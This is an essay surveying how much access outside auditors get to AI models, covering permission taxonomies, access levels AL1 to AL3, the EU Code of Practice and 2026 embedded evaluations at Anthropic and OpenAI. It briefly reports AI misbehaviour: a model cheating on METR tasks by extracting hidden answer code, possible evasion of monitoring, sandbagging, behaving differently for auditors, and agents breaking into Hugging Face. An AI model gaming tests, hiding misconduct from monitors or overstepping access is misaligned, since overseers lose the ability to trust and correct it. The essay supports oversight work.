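Outside-the-box access ranges from a short public summary of a model to the complete documentation of its training and testing. Casper and colleagues also discuss help from the developer's engineers. After METR evaluated an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Too much of this help would compromise the audit's independence, so Casper and colleagues suggest that developers respond to specific requests from the auditor.

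### Objections from auditors and about the tools

Some algorithm auditors do not want deeper access. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a working auditor, rejects all five weaknesses that Casper and colleagues attribute to black-box audits. mathbabe argues that an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, that finding the cause is a job for the engineers who fix it, and that an auditor who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest. mathbabe also denies that black-box auditors must invent their inputs, because they can use all the historical data on how a system treated real people.

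This argument is strong for a hiring or healthcare algorithm with years of recorded decisions. A language model awaiting release has no such record, and some of the harms that worry its testers would be rare and severe. An auditor can't wait for those harms to appear in the data, so evidence about causes becomes more valuable.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because querying a system gives concrete evidence about it, works whatever its design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also holds that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is reasonable when the test resembles real use, but less so if the model answers differently when the user appears to be an auditor. The paper does not settle when an audit needs deeper access.

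Another objection is that white-box tools were too immature in 2024 to justify the trouble of granting access. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody could yet explain a leading model's workings in detail, and that researchers often judged interpretability tools by intuition because few practical benchmarks existed. They reply that the most informative way to test the tools is to apply them to real systems, which requires partnerships with developers. They also worry that early practices will become rules. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

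The reply is a stronger argument for research access than for expecting immediate improvements in audits. But the objection applies mainly to interpretability, because an auditor can fine-tune a model or run a gradient-based attack without understanding how the model works.

### What auditors should report

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had and which methods they used, because readers can't interpret the results otherwise. "We found no dangerous behaviour" is stronger evidence after fine-tuning and attacks on the activations than after a week of prompting. Casper and colleagues also conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than queries alone, so anyone who wants a more thorough audit should arrange deeper access. Charnock and colleagues later built on these categories in their three access levels,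 AL1 to AL3.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on queries and limited documentation. They warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it leads regulators or the public to trust a system without good reason. Deeper access doesn't remove that danger. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor who depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to ask for more access.

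## Access as a list of separate permissions

An auditor who reports "grey-box access" may have seen a model's log-probabilities, some of its activations or both, and readers can't tell which. Bucknall and Trager avoid this problem by listing permissions instead of ranking them. Their 2023 taxonomy has 19 permissions, and a company could in principle grant or refuse each one separately. They designed it for transformer language models, and it only partly fits other kinds of system.

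### Nineteen permissions in five groups

The five groups of permissions are sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying and "meta". Most permissions let a researcher do something with a model. The meta group covers which models the researcher gets and what the company reveals about them.

Sampling covers three permissions: sending prompts automatically and reading the replies, seeing logits or probabilities, and choosing how the software draws each token. Millière (2022) needed only prompts and outputs to study how made-up words can be used to attack image generators.

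A single permission can cover several arrangements. A company that shares probabilities could report them for tokens the researcher names in advance, for the tokens the model wrote, or for the few most likely tokens at each position. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely a model was to answer "yes". If the company returns only the five most likely tokens and "yes" ranks sixth, the researcher learns only that "yes" was no more likely than the fifth token.

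Fine-tuning includes three permissions, for supervised training, training with a custom loss and reinforcement learning. The custom-loss permission also lets a researcher freeze some of a model's weights during training. In one project that Bucknall and Trager reviewed, Bakker and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model to help people with different preferences find agreement. Reinforcement learning is the hardest of the three to offer as a simple option because it can involve several training stages, extra models that predict how people would rate an answer, and people to supply the ratings.

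Inspecting covers five permissions: looking at weights, looking at activations and attention patterns, looking at gradients, looking at embeddings and the residual stream, and running custom calculations on any of these. Burns and colleagues (2022) ran such calculations on activations to find out whether a model internally separates true statements from false ones, without giving their method labelled answers.

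A researcher can sometimes run a calculation on activations without seeing them. A company could train a probe on its own servers and return only the score. In the earlier example of a chatbot and its users' politics, the auditor would learn how many of the 200 test conversations the probe sorted correctly but would not receive any activations.

Modifying includes four permissions and covers the same parts of the model, except gradients, which aren't used to produce an answer. Meng and colleagues (2023) used this kind of access to look for where GPT models store facts. They disrupted the numbers that represented a subject, such as a landmark, then restored individual activations to see which ones brought back the right answer.

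The meta group contains training data, checkpoints, model families and information such as a model's size, architecture and training procedure. A model family is a set of related models that differ systematically, for example in size or amount of fine-tuning. Ganguli and colleagues (2023) used one to study how well models of different sizes avoid biased answers when a prompt asks them to. Missing information can rule out a comparison. Wei and colleagues (2023) didn't compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 in an experiment on instruction training because they couldn't tell whether the two shared a base model.

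### Minimal sufficient access

Bucknall and Trager want companies to give all researchers, including trusted ones, *minimal sufficient access*, the least access that still makes a project possible. A list suits this principle because a company can limit each permission to what the project needs. A researcher studying how an ability grows with model size may need only the models' relative sizes, which a company can reveal without giving exact figures. A researcher who suspects that a test question was in the training data may only need to ask whether a particular string appears there.

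Somebody has to decide what a project needs before it starts, which is difficult because research often changes direction. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board, independent of the company's own research, weigh each proposal. Most researchers would get shallow access, and those who had earned more trust would get more sensitive permissions, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. They acknowledge that the board would face hard questions about who qualifies, what counts as research and how to decide fairly.

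Their main practical proposal is a research API, a programming interface with permissions that researchers need and commercial customers usually do not get. Beyond large-scale prompting, it would offer five things:

- Model information, including which model is answering, how large it is, how the company fine-tuned it and what data went into pretraining.
- Logits, probabilities and a choice of sampling methods. Researchers need probabilities to calculate a model's average loss.
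- Version stability, so that older models stay available after newer ones arrive and other groups can repeat an experiment.
- Fine-tuning, with supervised training as a minimum and more flexible methods for trusted researchers who can show they need them.
- Model families, with different sizes and different amounts and types of fine-tuning.

Bucknall and Trager consider version stability a core feature, but it is not among the 19 permissions. It concerns how long a permission lasts, and the list covers only operations.

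Bucknall and Trager's proposal would also limit what researchers can publish, because they would receive sensitive information about a model only if they agreed not to pass it on. A group could then be unable to publish the evidence for a conclusion that depends on the composition of the training data.

The research API leaves out every permission to inspect or modify a model's internals. Bucknall and Trager give two reasons. The first is that internals are sensitive. They write that someone with comprehensive access to activations can work out the weights approximately "without significant difficulty", so a company that showed activations freely might be giving the model away. The second is that the methods that use internals were immature. In 2023, researchers were developing most interpretability methods on very small models. Bucknall and Trager expected access to internals to become more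 important if reliable, standardised methods emerged.

The sensitivity argument is the more durable of the two because it doesn't depend on how good the methods are. The maturity argument is partly circular because, as Casper and colleagues argued, the tools are unlikely to mature without access to real systems.

Leaving out internals affects robustness research as well as interpretability. Robustness research studies how models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs, and Bucknall and Trager find that some of it requires gradients, which belong to the inspecting group. Robustness researchers could use the proposed API to fine-tune a model and read its probabilities, but they couldn't run a gradient-based attack on it.

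Permissions that seem harmless carry some risk too. Even ordinary replies can help others imitate a system. In 2023, several groups cheaply improved small models by fine-tuning them on text written by a more capable model. The research API would also be of little help to projects that depend on large amounts of human labelling, combine many models, or study pretraining.

### Aspects, styles and groups

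The 19 permissions mix two kinds of choice. "Inspecting activations" names an operation and the part of the model it applies to, whereas "training snapshots" names only a set of models. Kembery and colleagues keep these choices apart from each other and from the choice of who gets access, and they give each a name:

- A model aspect is a component of a model or information about it, such as its weights, code, outputs or training data.
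- An access style is what someone may do with an aspect, including any restrictions on use. They take their main examples (sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting and modifying) from Bucknall and Trager.
- An access group is a set of people with similar needs or permissions, such as a company's own staff, government safety institutes, trusted auditors, academic researchers or the public.

Different groups can have different styles of access to the same aspect, such as training data. A company might let its own staff read the whole dataset, let auditors check whether particular passages are in it, and give the public a short summary. A scale with a single level for "training data" could not record these differences.

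Not every style makes sense for every aspect, and new kinds of model may allow new styles. Kembery and colleagues therefore call existing taxonomies provisional. They also say that research on access has focused on public release and weights, and has neglected other groups and new combinations of access styles.

Kembery and colleagues warn that restricting access can do harm as well as granting it. For instance, fine-tuning can improve a model's performance in languages with little training data, so withholding it may disadvantage the people who speak them. In 2024 there was little evidence on how large these harms were or how much risk each style of access added. Kembery and colleagues want evaluators to repeat their tests under different styles of access and measure whether a model becomes more capable of harmful tasks or easier to attack. Separate permissions let an evaluator do this by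 testing a model with and without fine-tuning while holding everything else constant.

However, the permissions are not always separate in practice. Kembery and colleagues point out that someone with access to one component may be able to extract information about another. They cite Carlini and colleagues (2024), who stole part of a commercial language model. A company therefore has to consider some permissions together, since withholding the weights achieves less if other permissions let people extract them.

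### Commercial access in 2023 and 2026

Bucknall and Trager checked which of the 19 permissions ordinary customers could get from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 10 August 2023. OpenAI offered five: prompting, log-probabilities, sampling controls, supervised fine-tuning and access to a model family. Anthropic offered three of these and Google two. None of the companies offered any of the nine permissions to inspect or modify a model's internals. OpenAI and Google sold "embedding" services, which turned a customer's text into numbers but didn't show the embeddings inside the language model.

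The table compares that catalogue with later documentation, most of it from the second half of 2026.

| Permission | August 2023 | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | OpenAI: up to five tokens. Anthropic, Google: no | OpenAI: up to 20 tokens, on some models. Anthropic, Google: not through their OpenAI-compatible interfaces |
| Supervised fine-tuning | OpenAI: base GPT-3 models. Anthropic: customers could register interest. Google: no | OpenAI: active existing users, until January 2027. Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon |
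| Reinforcement fine-tuning | No | OpenAI: active existing users, until January 2027 |
| Custom loss | No | OpenAI: no |
| Reading or changing internals | No | OpenAI: no such option in its main request formats |
| Model information | No details of architecture, size or training | OpenAI: snapshot name, input and output limits, knowledge cut-off |

OpenAI's log-probabilities are now more detailed but harder to get. The API can return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support varies by model, according to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*. According to *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability setting unless they turn off the model's reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests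 to turn reasoning off, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models.

A researcher can therefore see the probability GPT-6 assigned to an answer only when the model answered without reasoning first. These probabilities are of limited use for studying a model's confidence after reasoning, and they are unavailable for the strongest models.

Support for logprobs has also differed between models with very similar names. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users compared error messages to work out what the various GPT-5 models accepted. A catalogue that gives each company a single tick or cross, as the 2023 one did, would now leave out much of what a researcher needs to know.

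Anthropic and Google both let customers send requests in OpenAI's format, which makes it easy to run the same experiment on several companies' models. But Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as "ignored", so requests that include them don't return log-probabilities. When Jiri_Podivin asked on Google's developer forum which features Google's version supported (*OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*), the answer was that log-probabilities did not yet work with Gemini in this format. That exchange is from 2025 or earlier, and it doesn't show what Google's own request format allows.

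Access to fine-tuning expanded after 2023 and then contracted. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had introduced reinforcement fine-tuning for its o4-mini reasoning model and supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer supplies a scoring program called a grader. OpenAI's reference for fine-tuning jobs also lists direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is better than the other.

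Researchers could use a grader for some of what they want from a custom loss, such as penalising answers that flatter the user. But a grader scores only the model's output, so they couldn't use one to penalise a pattern in the activations or freeze particular layers.

OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. An ordinary customer will then have fewer of the 19 permissions on OpenAI's models than in August 2023.

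Anthropic has offered much less fine-tuning. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Amazon's cloud service was the only fully managed one on which customers could fine-tune a Claude model. That model was Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's most compact at the time. Shankaran, the founder of CallSphere, wrote in 2026 that no later Claude model was available for fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than a statement from Anthropic, but if it is right, a study of how fine-tuning affects Claude has to use a model several generations old.

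Published information about models is mostly meant for people building products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the snapshot's name, the types of input it accepts, a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a knowledge cut-off of 30 April 2026. The cut-off date can help a researcher choose test questions the model is unlikely to have seen in training. None of these details reveals how many parameters the model has or what training stages it went through, the facts Bucknall and Trager had in mind.

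The rules on version stability are clear, but the notice periods are short. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance. It plans to shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. If a group has published results on that snapshot, the model may be gone before anyone else has tried to repeat the work. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but Bucknall and Trager wanted older models to remain routinely available to researchers.

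Open-weight models give researchers most of what these services withhold, but a group that uses one still depends on the developer for the training data, checkpoints and training details. Its results also may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

### Can a list serve as a standard?

The case for lists is strongest where a project needs one unusual permission. Suppose a university wants to test whether a little fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. It needs permission to prompt the model and to run supervised fine-tuning. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning appears only at levels that also include gradients, activations and weights. A company that offered only those levels would have to grant the university far more access than it needs or refuse the request. With a list, the company can grant just the two permissions and run the training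 on its own servers.

Lists are also better at recording change. Since 2023, OpenAI has quadrupled the number of tokens for which it can return log-probabilities, removed log-probabilities from its strongest models, and added reinforcement fine-tuning, which it has begun to withdraw. On a release gradient, OpenAI's service would have stayed at "API" throughout.

The main objection is that a list of 19 items is too long to serve as a standard. If each item were a yes or no, there would be 2^19, or 524,288, possible access profiles. Many of these make no sense, since few people would want to change a model's activations without being able to prompt it. But the real number could be larger, because many permissions come in degrees and companies set them separately for each model and group of users. A regulator can't easily write so many arrangements into a rule, and a small laboratory can't negotiate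 every item. OpenAI's early agreements with its four GPT-2 partners took a great deal of negotiation with far fewer options.

The number of permissions isn't a useful measure of access, because permissions aren't equally valuable. A researcher with prompting, log-probabilities and sampling controls could do very different work from one with prompting, activations and gradients, though both have three permissions.

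A list can also become outdated. Direct preference optimisation has no obvious place among the three fine-tuning permissions in the 2023 list. None of its 19 permissions covers access to the chain of thought, which OpenAI's API now hides.

Bundling permissions is the best reply to the objection about length. The research API is already a bundle, since it reduces the taxonomy to five features that a company could adopt together. Permissions could also be grouped by field, because Bucknall and Trager identify the ones that matter most in each. A bundle for evaluation might contain large-scale prompting, fine-tuning and information about training data, while one for interpretability would centre on reading and changing weights and activations.

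A standard could name a few bundles of permissions and list what each contains. A company could then offer "the evaluation bundle, without training data", and readers would know what was missing. The bundles need not be ranked from least to most access, because an evaluation group and an interpretability group could each hold permissions that the other lacks. Someone would still have to choose the contents and keep them current, but adding access to the chain of thought, for example, would change only one line of a bundle.

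## Access levels for audits and regulation

Regulators need short names for the sets of permissions they want companies to offer. Evaluators need them too, because otherwise they have to negotiate each permission afresh and describe the result in their own words. Charnock and colleagues propose three named levels for this purpose. They had a practical reason to do so, because companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "adequate" access to their most advanced models, but the Code leaves open what counts as adequate.

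Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, can miss an ability the model has (a false negative) or overstate what it can do (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues argue that better access reduces both errors, because it lets evaluators draw out more of the model's abilities and gives them the time and context to recheck surprising results.

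### Three dimensions, three levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three dimensions. Model access is what evaluators can do with the model. Model information is what the company tells them about its training data, how it deploys the model, and its internal tests and safeguards. The time frame is how long the evaluators have.

One dimension can only partly make up for another. Some flaws, such as backdoors, are very hard to find with prompts alone, even for evaluators who have seen all the training data. Extensive internal results are of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read them. Log-probabilities, however, can save time by replacing repeated runs. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 10% of the time, even 100 runs leave a margin of error of about six percentage points. Log-probabilities save much less time on a task that takes the model hours, because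 success doesn't depend on one word.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; switching classifiers on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss; full access to classifiers |
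| Training data | Topics and sources left out; risky topics included; areas covered by safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the company selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations; sampling settings | Design of the agent scaffold |
| Internal tests | Statements about the company's results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
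| Safeguards | List of safeguards; filter design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

In a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, evaluators with AL1 access can give the task to a helpful-only version, turn off the classifiers and read the chain of thought to see whether the model refused the task or tried and failed. At AL2 they can also fine-tune the model on hacking exercises, in case safety training has only hidden the skill. At AL3 they can search the activations for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

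Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for a significant jump in capabilities. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result. They believe companies could offer AL2 now. They acknowledge that evaluators might leak secrets, misuse a helpful-only model or carry know-how from one company to a competitor, but argue that temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site reading rooms already control similar risks in other industries. A company can also offer different levels for different dimensions, so a report that uses the labels may have to give one for each of the three dimensions.

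### Checking the levels against the EU Code

The Code is voluntary. Companies can use it or other means to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

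The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing a risk. Such a measure may rely on best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

This mapping is only approximate. The glossary gives three ways to arrive at an appropriate measure, but the measure must be suitable and necessary whichever way a company chooses. According to the chapter's first recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Calling AL1 best practice might therefore not be enough for a model whose risks are in doubt. Charnock and colleagues warn that neither best practice nor the state of the art guarantees compliance. But they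 also describe AL1 as the minimum appropriate level for frontier models, which a company could take as permission to offer nothing more.

The clearest gap in AL1 is the lack of fine-tuning. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, to draw out a model's abilities, and must match what the people likely to misuse the model could do. Appendix 3.3, which covers tests of safeguards under attack, also gives fine-tuning as an example. These rules apply to outside evaluators as well as the company's own teams. If the people likely to misuse a model could fine-tune it, an evaluator with AL1 access could not match them.

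It is less clear where white-box access belongs. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should get activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards "as appropriate". The Code doesn't rank these, whereas Charnock and colleagues put some at AL1 and others at AL3. They consider white-box access more innovative than the state of the art because outside evaluators had not piloted it on a closed model. But the Code's definition of the state of the art includes the forefront of research, and Charnock and colleagues cite studies of open models in which white-box methods found harmful behaviour that prompting missed. One could reasonably conclude that white-box access is already state of the art and that companies will often have to provide it. A company could reply that under Appendix 3.4 it should also consider the security risks of deeper access. Charnock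 and colleagues accept that the Code leaves room for this kind of disagreement.

The Code gives firmer support for AL1's helpful-only versions. Charnock and colleagues infer permission for this access from Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release, and argue that giving the same access before release would carry similar costs and risks. Appendix 3.4 names these versions directly, so the inference is unnecessary. Neither passage mentions the training checkpoints that AL1 also includes.

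The 20 business days also come from Appendix 3.4, which gives them as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, though Charnock and colleagues sometimes call them a requirement. The period covers designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, so a company might argue that one week with the finished model is enough if the evaluators spent the previous three weeks preparing. The wording doesn't clearly rule this out. Companies can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

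Measure 3.5 may matter more to independent researchers because it still applies after a model's release. In the text published by the European Commission (2025), companies agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. They must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators.

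The same measure protects evaluators who follow its rules on testing and disclosure. Companies may not retaliate against them or, except in rare cases, delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Companies also need permission to train on the evaluators' test data. The three access levels include none of these protections, though a researcher who fears a lawsuit might value them more than access to log-probabilities.

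### AEF-1 and the idea of sufficient access

AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations but does not rank levels of access. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators need enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. The standard also recommends giving them the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If users can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well.

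Bucknall and Trager's principle of minimal sufficient access limits how much access a company should give a researcher. AEF-1 sets a minimum level of access, below which an evaluation shouldn't go ahead. Both limits depend on the question under study, so someone has to decide what access each project needs.

Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 does not specify when each method is necessary. The recommendation on fine-tuning is more concrete, but it depends on what companies sell. Once OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs from customers in January 2027, evaluators will find it harder to use this recommendation to request fine-tuning access to OpenAI's models, even though someone who stole the weights could still fine-tune them.

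### Grading the audit's conclusions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Unlike AL1 to AL3, these levels describe how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions, which depends only partly on access.

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that mainly covers a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider it the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
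- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor the company continuously and be able to rule out significant deception. Neither level is feasible yet.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm inside a company that never releases it. Auditors might therefore need governance records, details of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff, as well as access to the model's internals.

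Suppose a company claims to monitor every internal use of its newest model. An evaluator with AL3 access could study the model's activations and filters in detail and still be unable to verify that claim. An auditor who could read the usage logs and interview engineers could check it without analyzing the model itself.

A company can grant AL2, but AAL-2 is an assurance level, so it also depends on the auditor's work and independence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

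A regulator could use only AAL-1 and AAL-2 today, since AAL-3 and AAL-4 cannot currently be achieved. Requiring AAL-2 would be simpler than specifying dozens of permissions, but somebody would have to judge whether each audit had achieved it, whereas a company can check AL2 against a list.

### What outside evaluators have received

According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had about a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is roughly a quarter of the 20 business days in AL1, which is supposed to represent accepted practice. AL1 is better understood as a collection of things companies have offered on separate occasions, with a time frame taken from the Code, than as the package evaluators usually get.

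Government institutes have also had some of the access in AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of the design, known vulnerabilities and classifier scores. But access to earlier versions doesn't guarantee that an institute can test what customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, which left outsiders relying on OpenAI's word.

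For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally, including raw chains of thought. METR used this access to study the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

The access for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is unusually well documented. METR (2026) lists four things that OpenAI provided:

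- API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards
- raw chains of thought
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risks.

OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents. The list doesn't include log-probabilities, fine-tuning, activations or gradients. The model access was therefore close to AL1, though without earlier checkpoints.

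METR used this access to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, such as by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. It was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Deeper access might have helped explain the cheating, but METR would still have had to decide how to score it.

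METR saw a greater need for access when assessing the model's behaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported fairly obvious misconduct. But if later models appear better behaved, evaluators will need to know whether the models have merely learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. According to METR, a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish this, because doing so requires deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

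OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. OpenAI could still have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By autumn 2026, evaluators were asking to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems such as the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. The paper also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

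Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on sabotage risks for a 2025 review, along with an internal team's draft review of the report and sample data from earlier tests (METR, 2025). METR had much more access for an assessment it published in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

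METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Researchers could hardly have reached these conclusions by querying a model, even with deep access to its internals. None of the three access levels includes interviews, headcounts or compute records, which fit much better in the organisation-wide audits of Brundage and colleagues.

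METR also examined Anthropic's account of these risks, using a private version of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can check much less of the evidence than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could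 not discuss. An access level describes only what the evaluator sees, so two AL3 evaluations could leave the public with very different amounts of evidence.

While METR was still working on that assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and office space. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the rules on publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it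 thinks a redaction is justified. These terms give Anthropic less control than it had over the November assessment, which began two months before the announcement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six evaluators to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them.

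These pilots seem to fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met the commitment.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The dispute is only days old, and outsiders can't yet tell which account is more accurate.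 Apollo had at least secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

"Employee-level access" is a poor name for an access level because employees have very different permissions. An engineer who trains models may share few permissions with a lawyer at the same company. A written list of the models, training stages and records that Apollo Research could examine would have let both sides check the complaint.

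### White-box access to closed models

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The best-documented evaluations since then are consistent with this. METR used queries, chains of thought and information from OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more access to the company itself in its assessment at Anthropic, through interviews and internal data, but that is outside-the-box access.

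The embedded arrangements may change this, if they haven't already. METR's team at Anthropic has internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors, and these could include tools for reading activations. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its work at OpenAI is an obvious opportunity for white-box research. Neither fact proves that outside evaluators have white-box access, because they can work on site with company equipment without permission to inspect a model's internals. The claim by Charnock and colleagues is therefore plausible but no longer safe to repeat without checking. A published report that names the model and describes an outside team's work with its activations or gradients would settle the question.

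## Whether deeper access includes shallower access

In the taxonomy that Charnock and colleagues propose, a company reaches the second access level, AL2, only if it already provides everything in the first, AL1, so the levels are ordered by definition. Casper and colleagues construct their levels in much the same way, repeating every technique from a lower level at the levels above it. But the access researchers have in practice depends on individual contracts and product decisions, and it often matches none of the levels exactly. These real combinations of access are much less obviously ordered.

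### A test for comparing two profiles

Access profile P dominates profile Q if a researcher with P can run every experiment possible under Q, using similar resources. P is deeper than Q if P dominates Q but Q doesn't dominate P. If neither dominates the other, they can't be ranked by depth, even if a company labels one as deeper.

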